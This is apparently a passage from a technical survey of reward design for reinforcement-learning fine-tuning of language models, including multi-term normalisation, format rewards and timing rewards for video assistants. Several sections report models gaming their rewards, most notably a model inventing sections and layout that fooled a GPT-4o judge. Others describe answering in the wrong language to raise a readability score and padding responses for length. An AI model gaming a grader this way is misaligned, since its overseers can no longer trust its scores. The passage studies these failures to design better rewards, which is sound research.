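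Removing the division can also prevent a model from learning a useful auxiliary behaviour. In the tool-calling runs of Liu and colleagues, correctness scores ranged from −3 to 3 and the format score was 0 or 1. Averaged over five runs, the share of correctly formatted outputs was 0% without the division and 76.3% under ordinary GRPO, although the accuracy of the calls hardly changed. This was probably because correctness outweighed the format score with its wider range. The model needed the division's amplification to learn the format on this task, even though the same amplification was harmful in ALFWorld.

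### Standardising each term separately

Even when no group fails outright, a reward term that varies more than the others can dominate the advantage. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues proved in *MO-GRPO* (2025) that, for uncorrelated terms and very large groups, the correlation between a term and GRPO's advantage equals that term's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total reward. If two terms have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are about 0.20 and 0.98. An all-fail group is the extreme case, where the task term's standard deviation is zero.

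MO-GRPO standardises each term within the group before adding them:

Aᵢ = Σₖ (rᵢₖ − μₖ) / σₖ

Here rᵢₖ is rollout i's reward on term k, and μₖ and σₖ are that term's mean and standard deviation in the group. Two uncorrelated terms now each have a correlation of about 0.71 with the advantage, whatever their original scales.

Ichihara and colleagues tested this on translation, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Under GRPO, Llama-3.2-3B learned to raise its Japanese readability score by answering in English. In the Chinese version of the task, 68.7% of its outputs after GRPO training were not in Chinese, compared with 14.7% before training and 5.6% under MO-GRPO. A separate language model compared each method's translations with the original model's. It preferred the MO-GRPO translations 71.7% of the time and the GRPO translations 33.2% of the time.

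Much of that gap came from a flaw in the readability measure. Adding a large penalty for text in the wrong language raised GRPO's preference rate to 71.5% and MO-GRPO's to 74.0%. Fixing each term's mean and standard deviation in advance also prevented the hacking, so the benefit seems to come more from putting the terms on comparable scales than from standardising within each group.

Under MO-GRPO, a designer's weight on a reward cancels in every group where that reward varies, including those with correct answers, because multiplying a reward by 0.1 also multiplies its standard deviation by 0.1. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that giving every objective equal influence is a poor fit when one matters more than another, and suggest weighting the standardised terms instead.

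GDPO, the method of Liu and colleagues, does this:

Aᵢ = Σₖ wₖ (rᵢₖ − μₖ) / σₖ

It then standardises the advantages again across the whole training batch. In the all-fail group from the start of this section, correctness contributes nothing and formatting, weighted at 0.1, contributes ±0.1. In the group with one correct answer, the correct rollout gets about 1.83. The final step divides both values by the same number, so their ratio stays the same. But if every group in the batch failed, this division would cancel the 0.1 weight again.

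Liu and colleagues designed GDPO for a different problem, the information lost when rewards are added before they are normalized. In a group of two rollouts, GRPO assigns the same pair of advantages whether the better rollout satisfies one more term than the other or two more. GDPO makes the advantages twice as large in the second case. It also gives different advantages to rollouts that earn the same total from different terms, as long as those terms are not satisfied equally often in the group.

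GDPO beat GRPO in most of the comparisons. In tool calling with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, its accuracy was 2.6 points higher and its share of correctly formatted outputs was 4.3 points higher. On AIME, with the 4,000-token limit, GDPO scored between 2.3 and 6.3 points higher than GRPO on three models. Training with GDPO under that limit still lowered all three models' scores, from 29.8% to 29.4%, from 55.4% to 53.1%, and from 63.7% to 56.9%.

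### Moving weight away from mastered terms

Standardising each term creates a new problem late in training. Once a model has nearly mastered a format, the few remaining differences in format are mostly due to chance, but dividing by the standard deviation still scales them up to the same size as earlier differences. Two methods try to reduce a term's weight as the model masters it.

Stage-aware weighting (SAW), from He and colleagues, uses the coefficient of variation, which is a term's standard deviation divided by its mean over the batch. Each term's weight is its share of the total:

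wₖ = CVₖ / Σⱼ CVⱼ

As a model masters a term, the term's mean score rises, its spread shrinks and SAW lowers its weight. SAW's gains were small. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model calling tools, adding SAW raised accuracy from 32.6% to 33.5% with GRPO and from 33.8% to 34.0% with GDPO. For summaries scored out of 20, the gains were 0.6 and 0.3 points. SAW added less than 3% to training time. With ordinary GRPO, SAW's weights apply before the division, so they still cancel in all-fail groups.

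Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, start from GDPO and measure mastery directly. Let sₖ be the batch's average reward on term k, rescaled so that 0 is the lowest possible value and 1 the highest. The adjusted weight is

wₖ(1 − sₖ)^γ,

where γ controls how strongly mastery reduces the weight. Suppose the model satisfies a length limit 95% of the time and answers correctly 30% of the time. With equal starting weights and γ = 0.75, correctness counts about seven times as much as length.

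A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model was trained with a length reward that began to fall at 1,024 tokens and reached zero at 2,048. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GRPO | 33.2% | 834 |
| GDPO | 42.6% | 487 |
| SAW | 47.4% | 855 |
| Saturation-aware, γ = 0.75 | 49.9% | 856 |

This is the strongest result for adaptive weights, because GRPO lost almost 15 points and the saturation-aware method lost none. Its lead over SAW is about as large as the variation between training runs, and part of its lead over GDPO may come from its longer responses. Wang and colleagues also point out that a low average reward does not prove that a model can still improve. A term the model cannot learn keeps its high weight indefinitely, and the method does not guarantee that the model will retain what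 it has mastered.

### Gains in one setting and collapse in another

MO-GRPO collapsed in Li and colleagues' mathematics runs and did no better in their programming runs. In ALFWorld, Wang tried a version of separate standardisation that limited the prediction term's contribution to λ. This prevented a complete collapse, but the two runs reached only 27.9% and 32.1% in the final evaluation, below the matched runs without the prediction reward.

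The translation experiments were more favourable. The models could already translate, and the accuracy reward gave partial credit, so task scores within a group were rarely identical. A translation can also be both accurate and readable. Li and colleagues used hard problems with yes-or-no rewards, and their auxiliary terms conflicted with most of the correct answers the models could produce. They also wanted correctness to take priority, whereas MO-GRPO gives the terms equal influence.

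In their theory, the outcome depends heavily on the overlap between terms, which is the share of responses that can satisfy both. With groups of eight and worked attempts that succeed 90% of the time, MO-GRPO drifts to the shortcut if the overlap is below about 18%. Above that level, a policy that starts with mostly worked attempts can keep producing them, even where it would stop under ordinary GRPO. If worked attempts succeed 75% of the time or less, MO-GRPO drifts to the shortcut even with an overlap of 60%.

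GDPO's better results came with a much longer length limit than the 200 tokens Li and colleagues used. They did not test SAW, the saturation-aware method, or GDPO with a small auxiliary weight. The starting rates in their runs suggest that SAW would begin badly. SAW weights each reward by its coefficient of variation, which is √((1 − p)/p) for a yes-or-no reward earned with probability p, so rarely earned rewards get high weights. Before training, 6.8% of the smaller model's responses were correct and 2.4% were under 200 tokens, so SAW would initially give brevity about 63% of the total weight.

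The saturation-aware method would start with nearly equal weights and reduce the brevity weight as responses became shorter. It would have to reduce that weight while the model was still writing worked solutions. In the Lagrangian runs, a similar reduction came too late.

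## What happens when a model is paid for the form of its answer?

Training on a format reward alone has raised some models' test scores and ruined another's. The outcome seems to depend on what the model could already do and on how the test extracts answers from its output.

### Rewarding tags alone

One run trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, an open model with half a billion parameters, on 100 problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. The model generated eight responses per problem, each with at most 512 tokens. The prompt asked for step-by-step working and a final answer inside answer tags. The reward depended only on the tags, not on whether the answer was correct. Every 20 training steps, the model answered 50 evaluation problems, and a program took the last number in each response as its answer.

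| Training step | Correct format | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.8% | 22.8% |
| 20 | 96.8% | 6.0% |
| 40 | 99.8% | 3.7% |
| 100 | 100% | 2.5% |

Most of the loss in accuracy came in the first 20 steps, while the model was still learning the tags. After that, nearly every rollout earned the full reward, so most groups contained no differences in reward for GRPO to learn from. Training no longer made the model less accurate, but it didn't restore the lost accuracy either.

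Misread answers probably don't explain the fall in accuracy. In a check of 500 responses from the same set-up, the last-number rule accepted 128 of 140 correct answers and wrongly accepted 5 others. But those responses came from a model that was still right 28% of the time, so the check is weaker evidence of how well the rule works on a model whose accuracy has collapsed.

Two companion runs suggest that the damage came from the lack of a reward for correctness. With a reward for correctness only, accuracy rose from 25.8% to 33.5%, and the share of answers in the correct format fell from 39.0% to 6.2%. With weights of 0.7 for correctness and 0.3 for format, accuracy rose to 32.5% and correct formatting to 83.8%. Each setup was run only once, so the one-point difference in accuracy between these two runs means little, but the drop from 22.8% to 2.5% is much harder to attribute to chance.

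### Format as a substitute for correct answers

In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) found almost the opposite. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a specialised mathematics model, on 17,000 problems, many of them from competitions. Their format reward gave one point to any response that put a valid mathematical expression in a box, the usual way to mark a final answer in mathematical typesetting. A response with "1" in the box got the point on any problem, but one with an empty box did not.

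For about 15 steps, this model improved as fast as one rewarded for correct answers, and it made about 85% of the total gain in those steps. Then it levelled off. It finished with an average of 51.6% on three mathematics benchmarks, up from 36.6% before training. The model rewarded for correct answers reached 53.0%.

The model had mostly learned to present answers it could already produce. In a separate test on the MATH500 benchmark, format-only training raised the share of well-formed responses from 87.3% to 96.3% and accuracy from 61.7% to 70.1%. If the additional well-formed responses were correct as often as the well-formed ones before training, they would account for about 6.4 of the 8.4 points gained in accuracy. The original model also tended to write its boxed answer repeatedly, but this stopped within 15 training steps.

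Other results from Xin and colleagues support this explanation. With 64 tries per problem, the model solved 94.0% of MATH500 both before and after format-only training. Supervised training on the model's own well-formed responses, right or wrong, raised single-try accuracy to 71.3%, about as much as the format reward did. Supervised training on supplied solutions lowered single-try accuracy to 51.3%.

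The answer extractor, the program that finds the final answer in a response, therefore affects how much a model appears to learn from a format reward. If the extractor looks for a boxed answer, a model scores higher just by learning to box its answers. The last-number rule could already extract most of the half-billion-parameter model's answers without tags, so learning to use the tags could add little to its score.

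A further run of that small model shows how much an extractor can exaggerate improvement. The reward, which also served as a test score, counted an answer only if it was correct and inside the tags. By that measure, accuracy rose from 10.0% to 27.0%, while correct format rose from 41.7% to 89.0%. Under the last-number rule, accuracy rose only from 26.5% to 28.2%.

The extractor explains why the small model gained nothing from its tags, but not why it lost most of its accuracy. The most likely reason is the starting model. A format reward reinforces whatever the model was doing when it produced a well-formed response. A mathematics model limited to 3,072 tokens usually works through a problem before boxing the answer, so it keeps doing this during training. A much weaker model limited to 512 tokens may produce the tags most reliably when it guesses. This is a conjecture, because the two experiments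 also differed in their prompts and data.

Xin and colleagues repeated the comparison with other starting models. The table gives average accuracy on the same three benchmarks.

| Starting model | Before training | Format only | Correctness only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1% | 41.0% | 43.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6% | 51.6% | 53.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2% | 62.6% | 64.5% |
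| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base | 0.3% | 13.2% | 13.1% |
| OctoThinker-8B (based on Llama) | 18.7% | 30.4% | 38.7% |
| Mathstral-7B (based on Mistral) | 23.6% | 27.7% | 32.9% |

The format reward produced at least three-quarters of the available gain for the Qwen and DeepSeek models, but only 59% for OctoThinker and 44% for Mathstral. All six models had already received extra training in mathematics, so the table doesn't cover weak general-purpose models. Xin and colleagues expect little benefit unless the starting model is already strong at the task.

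They also tried to get past the plateau without using correct answers, by adding a reward for length. This reward rose until a response reached half the maximum length, then fell, and badly formatted responses could not earn it. With it, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 56.8%, higher than the 53.0% it reached with correct answers. The lead is less impressive than it looks, because more than half of it comes from two problems on AIME 2024, a benchmark with only 30 problems.

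The method depends on the designer choosing a suitable length. When the reward peaked at a tenth of the maximum length, responses kept shrinking, and accuracy rose early but then fell. Another version combined correctness with a bonus that grew steadily with length, and by step 54 the length limit was cutting off 52.9% of responses. The better-designed reward still left some padding. In one response to a problem about dog walkers, the model repeatedly wrote that it would solve the equation again and got x = 0 each time, a value not allowed in the problem.

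### Why hard problems favour well-formed wrong answers

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, worked out how a format reward changes the reasoning a model learns. They treat a response as a stretch of reasoning, z, followed by an answer. A correct answer earns α, a well-formed wrong answer earns β and a badly formed answer earns γ, with α > β > γ. Every correct answer counts as well formed. The average reward for reasoning z is then

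γ + (α − β) × P(correct | z) + (β − γ) × P(well formed | z).

P(correct | z) is the probability that reasoning z leads to a correct answer, and P(well formed | z) is the probability that it leads to a well-formed one. On a hard problem, P(correct | z) is close to zero for every z the model is likely to write, so the format part of the reward determines which reasoning becomes more common.

As in the earlier comparison of worked attempts and guesses, a quick guess then beats a long derivation that often misses the closing tag.

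Zhou and colleagues describe the update as two pulls, one towards reasoning that ends in correct answers and one towards reasoning that ends in well-formed answers. Each pull is proportional to how often the model already produces that kind of answer, so on hard problems the pull towards correctness weakens while the pull towards form can stay strong. If derivations and guesses are both always well formed, the pull towards form favours neither, as with the harmless format terms described earlier.

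Designers sometimes give well-formed wrong answers a negative reward to discourage them. Zhou and colleagues point out that a negative reward alone does not help, because only the differences α − β and β − γ matter. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a well-formed wrong one −0.5 and a badly formed one −1. Adding 1 to each reward and halving the results gives 1, 0.25 and 0, and GRPO's advantages are the same under both schemes. Removing the incentive for form means setting β equal to γ, so that a wrong answer earns the same whether or not it is well formed.

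Zhou and colleagues also propose dividing each part of the reward by the model's current success rate on it. If 1% of answers are correct and 90% are well formed, a correct answer counts a hundred times as much as before and a well-formed one about 1.1 times as much. This doesn't help when a group has no correct answers, because there is no reward for correctness to scale up. They derived the correction as a side result and used weighted supervised training in their experiments instead, so its practical value is unknown.

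### Filling the tags without reasoning

Format rewards often require a model to reason inside one pair of tags and answer inside another. A program can easily check for the tags, but it is harder to check that the text inside the first pair is reasoning.

Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, studied two ways models misuse reasoning tags on medical exam questions. In one example, about a man with itchy, watery eyes, the model's reasoning section named ketotifen eye drops as the best treatment without explaining why, and the model then chose that option. In the other, the model discussed the options at length, but before the reasoning tags. That discussion may be honest work, and its placement matters mainly to a person or program that reads only the tagged section.

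Their reward started from a score for the chosen option and subtracted two penalties:

R = 1.0 × answer score − 0.5 × early-answer penalty − 0.3 × structure penalty

The answer score was 1 for a correct, properly formatted answer, 0 for a wrong but properly formatted one and −1 for one that was wrong and badly formatted. For the early-answer penalty, a small language model compared the reasoning section with stock phrases such as "the correct answer is". If the similarity score of the closest match passed a threshold, the penalty equalled that score. The structure penalty was a fixed amount, applied when the model wrote too many words before the reasoning tag.

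After training on 1,000 questions, two 3-billion-parameter models answered 200 questions from the same collection and 200 from a different health benchmark. The table shows the share of responses that the two detectors flagged.

| Model and training | Same collection | Different benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, original | 60% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuned without penalties | 23% | 45% |
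| Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuned with penalties | 5% | 20% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, original | 3% | 30% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned without penalties | 11% | 32% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned with penalties | 6% | 36% |

The penalties seem to have helped Qwen, whose accuracy on the first collection was 40% with them and 34% without. Llama's results were mixed. On the unfamiliar benchmark, the Llama version with penalties had the most flagged responses and the lowest accuracy, 15% compared with 20% without them.

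Tarek and Beheshti call these figures hacking rates, but the original Qwen model, which had none of this training, had the highest rate, so much of what they measured must be ordinary failure to follow instructions. The training penalties relied on the same detectors, so a model could avoid them by dropping the stock phrases without reasoning any better. In a test of different thresholds, the early-answer detector flagged at most 1% of responses even without the penalties. Nearly all the improvement in that test came from models writing less text before the reasoning tag, so the experiment shows little about how to stop a model from skipping its reasoning.

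### One delimiter for every task

A model can also score zero on a task because it puts its final answers in the wrong format. *RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of mathematics, programming, translation and conversation. GSM8K problems required four hash signs before the final answer, while MATH problems required the answer in a box. In three of the runs, the reward came from a learned reward model and had no explicit format term.

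All three models scored 0.0% on GSM8K after training, down from 32.0%. Their MATH scores rose from 19.8% to 35.8%, 67.0% and 72.6%. Feng and colleagues read the responses and found that the models had put every answer in a box, including the GSM8K answers. The extractor searched for hash signs, which the GSM8K responses did not contain.

The reward models apparently gave boxed solutions high scores even though they broke the formatting instruction. A zero on GSM8K therefore does not mean that the trained models had lost the ability to do arithmetic, though any software that relied on the hash signs would still fail. The same starting model reached 95.3% on GSM8K when trained with a rule that rewarded only an exact match with the right number. Much of the rise from 32.0% probably also came from learning the delimiter, since that is a low score on grade-school problems for a model that can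 exceed 70% on MATH after training.

### A layout that persuaded the judge

A language model that grades answers can reward a layout that isn't part of its instructions. Su (2026), in *When the Judge Gets Played*, found a case by accident while comparing 16 training runs, pairing four open models with four reward mixtures. In one run, Qwen3-4B trained only on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that require combining several pieces of information. GPT-4o compared each answer with the reference answer and gave one point if it judged it correct.

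After about 400 uneventful steps, judged accuracy on HotpotQA rose from about 30% to 95% within a few hundred steps. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that the model never trained on, it rose from about 5% to 95%. The same judge graded both sets. None of the other 15 runs showed such a jump.

Su then checked whether responses contained the reference answer or its main words. On a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of the responses correct, but only 6.7% of all responses passed the reference check. Of those marked correct, 85% failed it. The original model had scored 5.3% with the judge and 8.0% on the reference check, so training had not made the answers more accurate. Su does not explain why the judged score on this sample was so far below the 95% in the training curve.

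The model had learned to write longer responses with headings, bold text and bullet points. On HotpotQA, 59% of its responses had headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% had made-up sections with titles such as "Key context". GPT-4o's grading mistakes were consistent. It graded the same SimpleQA responses five times, and the scores stayed between 32% and 34%.

To test whether layout alone could change the judge's scores, Su had GPT-4o add headings and bullet points to other models' responses without changing the answers. The original model's judged accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 5.3% to 17.3%, and to 20.0% when GPT-5 did the reformatting. Layout seems to account for 12 to 15 points, about half of the 26-point gap between the original and the trained model. The invented context may account for some of the rest. This estimate assumes that the reformatting models added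 no correct information, and Su did not report repeating the reference check on the reformatted text.

Reformatting affected the trained model's own responses less consistently. Its SimpleQA score rose by 10 points when GPT-4o reformatted the responses and fell by about 1 when GPT-5 did. Its HotpotQA score fell by 4 to 5 points with either reformatter. Su takes this as evidence that the model had already learned a layout close to the one the judge scores highest. That explanation fits three of the four comparisons, but not the 10-point gain on SimpleQA.

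Su later replaced the long grading prompt, which included worked examples and rules for special cases, with five lines asking whether the two answers meant the same thing. The exploit has not reappeared in many further runs, which is encouraging. But it had appeared in only one of 16 runs with the old prompt, and Su did not report repeating the original run with each prompt.

### Do more terms make a better reward?

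Designers often respond to a shortcut by adding another term to the reward. Pradipta's bachelor's thesis, *Shaping Reasoning Through Rewards*, compared a simple reward with two that had more terms. Pradipta trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO on 1,000 GSM8K problems, five times with each reward. All three rewards were zero if the response had the wrong format.

| Term | Simple | Four terms | Five terms |
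|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Format | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Length | – | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Little repetition | – | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Phrases such as "Step 1" or "First" | – | – | 0.1 |

The simple reward produced an average accuracy of 48.4% on the GSM8K test problems, compared with 22.8% and 29.9% for the two longer ones. With the simple reward, 64.9% of responses contained step-by-step reasoning, although nothing rewarded it directly.

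The formulas suggest one way the longer rewards could have done harm. The length term rose with response length up to a cap of 500, whether the answer was right or wrong. Under the five-term reward, a bare wrong answer in the correct format earned about 0.01, while a wrong answer padded to the cap, with three step phrases and no repetition, earned about 0.19. A correct answer still earned far more, but when every answer in a group was wrong, the model could learn only to pad its responses and add step phrases.

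With five runs per reward, one lucky run is unlikely to have produced the result. The runs support the conclusion that these longer rewards, with these weights, worked worse for this model on this task, but we can't tell from them which term was responsible, because Pradipta added length and repetition and cut the format weight from 0.2 to 0.05 all at once. Under the longer rewards, a short wrong answer received almost the same reward with good format as with bad, so the model may have learned the tags poorly and lost some accuracy as a result. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was also fifty times the one Xin and colleagues used and may have made training less stable.

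The comparison also doesn't establish that fewer reward terms are better in general. When Xin and colleagues added a length term to their format reward, accuracy rose, but the term stopped rewarding extra length halfway to the limit.

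## How do assistants that choose when to speak game rewards for timing?

An assistant can learn to talk too much if the reward for one well-timed reply is much larger than the total penalty for many badly timed ones. If most moments call for silence, it may instead learn never to speak.

*MMDuet2*, a video assistant with 3 billion parameters, has shown both failures. During training, it chose between a reply and "NO REPLY" after every four seconds of video. Its training data marked the spans of each video where the assistant should answer and gave a reference answer for each.

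### Scoring answers over time

The data had no labels for exactly when in a span the model should speak, because such times are hard to annotate, so the developers rewarded good answers more the earlier they came. A language model judge scored each reply from 0 to 4 against the reference answer. Each score held until the next reply in the span, forming a stepped curve over time. The curve started at 0.5 so that silence earned more than a worthless answer. The main reward term was the area under this curve as a fraction of the largest possible area.

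Suppose a span lasts 20 seconds. The model gives a mediocre answer after 8 seconds, which scores 2, and a perfect one after 12. The area is then

(8 × 0.5 + 4 × 2 + 8 × 4) / (20 × 4) = 0.55.

Silence would have earned 0.125. The official code counts only half of each delay, which raises the 0.55 to 0.775, so a perfect answer at the very end of a span gains half as much as an immediate one.

The full reward is three times the average area over all spans, minus the penalties for repeated content, replies outside the spans, and repeated openings.

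### What one more reply costs

Liang and colleagues worked out the price of an extra reply. In their account, the penalty for speaking outside the spans is 0.5 times the share of outside turns on which the model speaks. Take a video with 3 spans and 100 turns outside them. One false reply costs 0.5 / 100 = 0.005. A perfect answer at the start of a span raises that span's area from 0.125 to 1, which adds 3 × 0.875 / 3 = 0.875 to the reward. Speaking therefore pays whenever the chance of such a success is above

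0.005 / (0.875 + 0.005) ≈ 0.6%.

A model that spoke on all 100 turns outside the spans would lose only 0.5, less than it gains from one perfect answer. The incentive to speak unnecessarily grows as events become rarer, because the reward for each span rises and the penalty for each false reply shrinks.

The numbers were less extreme in training, where MMDuet2's clips lasted 20 to 60 seconds, or about 5 to 15 turns. With one span and ten outside turns, a false reply lowers the reward by 0.05, and the break-even chance is about 2%. The exact form of the penalty is also unclear. The MMDuet2 paper describes it as the share of all replies that fall outside the spans, so one false reply alongside three good ones would lower the reward by 0.125. Liang and colleagues instead divide the number of false replies by the number of turns. *Turns Matter* (Dong, Tian and colleagues, 2026), which trained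 models on the same reward, does too. Under either version, the total penalty cannot exceed 0.5.

Under Liang and colleagues' formula, a second reply within a span raises the area if it scores better than the last one, lowers it if it scores worse, and leaves it unchanged if the scores are equal. This contradicts their conclusion that retrying has no penalty. A retry helps mainly when the current score is low. For example, if that score is 1 and a new reply is equally likely to get 0 or 3, speaking again raises the score by half a point on average.

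The repetition penalty, which is twice the share of replies that add no new information, limits this mostly at the start. After three distinct replies, the first repeat adds 0.5 to the penalty, but the tenth adds only about 0.04. The formula can even reward false replies. If one reply in four is a repeat, the penalty is 0.5. Adding an irrelevant reply with new content makes it one in five and lowers the penalty to 0.4. That reduction of 0.1 far exceeds the 0.005 penalty for the false reply.

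### Is the reward the only cause?

When the MMDuet2 developers removed the penalty for speaking outside spans, the average number of replies on short web videos rose from 3.3 to 8.4, and the area score rose from 53.3 to 62.7 out of 100. On first-person videos, the model replied at almost every turn, and the developers abandoned the test because a single example could take more than 20 minutes. Removing the repetition penalty raised the share of duplicate replies on first-person videos from 8.1% to 31.9% and also raised the area score slightly.

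The penalty for false replies therefore restrained the model, even though the penalty for each one was small. Part of the reason may be that GRPO divides by the spread of rewards, which amplifies a small penalty when all four rollouts for a clip earn similar areas.

MMDuet2 still replied too often. On the visual part of the OmniPro benchmark, it produced 6,961 replies for 1,723 events that called for one. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the reward rather than to a failure of optimisation, but experiments by Dong and colleagues suggest that the optimiser also contributed.

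GRPO gives every turn in a rollout the same advantage, so a good early answer can also make a redundant later reply more likely. To correct this, Dong and colleagues calculated the reward each rollout would have received if the model had stayed silent from a given turn onwards, and subtracted it from the final reward. A later reply then no longer got credit for earlier success. Of 2,972 repetitive replies sampled from training, ordinary GRPO would have reinforced 722. The correction made the advantage negative for 432 of those 722.

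They also changed how much each turn counts in the update. "NO REPLY" is only a few tokens long, so when the update averages over tokens, a full-sentence reply has much more influence than a decision to wait. Giving each turn equal weight, with the reward unchanged, cut the share of outside turns on which the model spoke from 53.7% to 28.9%. The average reward late in training rose from 0.657 to 0.711, which suggests that the reward did not favour the extra replies in these runs.

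The benchmark results were less consistent. The credit correction alone raised repetition to 15.5%, from 6.1% under ordinary GRPO, and only the two changes together brought it back down to 6.0%. With both changes, the timing score on another benchmark rose from 17.7 to 21.6. This four-point gain is weak evidence, because the score ranged from 9.7 to 21.6, with no clear pattern, when Dong and colleagues varied the strength of the correction.

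### Charging for every reply

Liang and colleagues replaced the area term with a version of the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of replies that match an event) with recall (the share of events that get a reply). A matching procedure pairs replies with spans so that each reply and each span belongs to at most one pair, and it picks the pairing with the highest total value. The reward is

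R = (1 + β²) × Σ cᵢwᵢ / (m + γu + β²n).

Here cᵢ is the judge's score for matched reply i, between 0 and 1, and wᵢ is its timing weight. There are m matched replies, u unmatched replies and n spans. The timing weight is 1 anywhere inside the span and falls gradually to 0 outside it, so this reward no longer favours early answers within a span. A format term with a weight of 0.1 rewards well-formed output.

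A repeated reply now counts as unmatched and enlarges the denominator. The designer can raise γ to penalize unmatched replies more, or raise β to penalize missed spans more. Suppose the model has answered two of three spans perfectly and is deciding whether to speak again. With both settings at 1, the reward is currently 0.8. A success would raise it to 1 and a false reply would lower it to 0.67, so speaking raises the expected reward if the chance of success is above 40%. Raising only γ to 1.5 moves this threshold to 48%, while raising only β to 1.5 moves it to 23%.

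The formula does not penalize false replies in a rollout that has answered no span, because the numerator is zero however many false replies the model adds. On clips where no rollout answers a span, this term cannot train the model to avoid false replies.

Liang and colleagues trained two models, each with a different setting at 1.5, and tested both on OmniPro. The content score also depends on whether the matched replies were correct.

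| Model | Replies per event | Precision | Recall | Timing F1 | Content F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMDuet2 | 4.04 | 0.161 | 0.652 | 0.259 | 0.103 |
| Matched reward, β = 1.5 | 1.63 | 0.320 | 0.521 | 0.396 | 0.154 |
| Matched reward, γ = 1.5 | 0.71 | 0.418 | 0.295 | 0.346 | 0.138 |

The γ model made 82.5% fewer replies than MMDuet2 but missed 70% of the events. The β model kept 80% of MMDuet2's recall with 40% of the replies.

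Dividing content F1 by timing F1 gives the average correctness of the well-timed replies. This average is about 0.40 for MMDuet2, 0.39 for the β model and 0.40 for the γ model. The new reward removed badly timed replies without making the well-timed ones more accurate.

Part of the gain may have come from something other than the new reward. MMDuet2's developers did not release the model they had used as the starting point for reinforcement learning, so Liang and colleagues rebuilt it from the published recipe. They compared their models with the finished MMDuet2 rather than with the rebuilt model trained on the old reward. The test also resembles the new reward, since both match replies to events one to one.

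### When almost any moment is a good one

The matched reward sometimes makes a model reply more often. On the first-person videos of ProactiveVideoQA, a benchmark with marked answer spans, MMDuet2 gave only 0.54 replies per expected answer and stayed silent throughout 39.6% of the videos. The β model gave 1.72 replies per answer and the γ model 0.79, and both raised timing F1 from 0.248 to about 0.42.

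The other three parts of the benchmark showed no such gain. On television clips and surveillance footage, the β model roughly matched MMDuet2. On web videos, timing F1 fell from 0.718 to 0.680 with the β setting and to 0.495 with the γ setting.

Liang and colleagues attribute the web result to the annotations. The answer spans cover 81% of the running time, so a reply at a random moment has an 81% chance of landing in one. A model trained to reply less often therefore loses recall on the web data and gains little precision. Penalizing replies can improve timing only if the annotations separate good moments to reply from bad ones.

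### Collapse into silence

*From Perception to Prediction and Intervention* (Cui, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested MMDuet2 on different tasks, such as warning a driver of a collision or reminding a shopper of a forgotten item. MMDuet2 had talked too much on OmniPro, but here it gave no reply in 93% of the periods that called for one, and it never warned of an accident. Its training on descriptive answers may have contributed to the silence, since many of these tasks required a fixed word or number.

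General-purpose models that had no training in when to speak often spoke too much, so excessive replies are not always a sign of reward hacking. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, for example, gave three or more replies in 53 of 100 accident periods.

Cui and colleagues suspect that models stay silent because most turns in their training data call for no reply. MMDuet2's development supports this. When its developers sampled one frame per second during supervised training, before any reinforcement learning, the model ended up writing "NO REPLY" every time. Sampling one frame every two seconds prevented this.

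To train a less silent model, Cui and colleagues gave rare decisions more weight in supervised training and then used a reward that gives nothing for silence. For accident warnings, the reward was exp(−0.05 × d), where d is the number of seconds between the model's closest warning and the right moment. Each additional output reduced the reward by 0.2. If the model gave no correct warning, the reward was −0.2 for each output, or zero if it stayed silent.

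A model can also earn some of this reward with a single warning, even if it has seen no danger, because the formula treats every clip as containing an accident and the required output is always the word "Warning". A warning 10 seconds too early still earns 0.61.

The results are consistent with a model that learned to warn early. It rose from 41.8 to 87.6 out of 100 on a score that gives credit for early warnings, but only from 30.9 to 32.9 on a stricter score that doesn't. Fewer repeated warnings explain some of the first gain, since the original model would have scored 69.2 without the deduction for repeats. An early warning can also be useful to a driver. But the test seems to have included no accident-free videos, since MMDuet2 stayed silent and scored zero. Such a test could not have exposed a model that warned in every video.

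### Rewarding timing and leaving content alone

A reward for timing alone might seem to invite a model to write anything at the right moment. Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SyncPro*, tried it with a 4-billion-parameter model that keeps private notes on the video and writes its replies separately. Supervised training taught it what to say. The reinforcement learning reward then ignored content and measured only the F1 score of its reply times, matched one to one with the annotated windows:

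R = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

TP counts matched replies, FP counts false replies, and FN counts missed windows. To prevent a bias towards silence or speech, Tian and colleagues sampled equally from clips that called for one reply and clips that called for several, and equally from clips with short quiet stretches and clips with long ones.

When the model responded, its answers were correct 79.4% of the time before this training and 79.1% after. It gave the right answer within two seconds of the right time in 30.8% of test cases before the training and 33.6% after. On a second benchmark, timing F1 improved on two tasks and fell from 28.1 to 26.9 on a third, which tests whether the model waits until it has seen enough evidence to answer.

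The answers probably kept their quality because the training was short, a single pass over 800 examples. Nothing in the reward would stop them from getting worse in a longer run.

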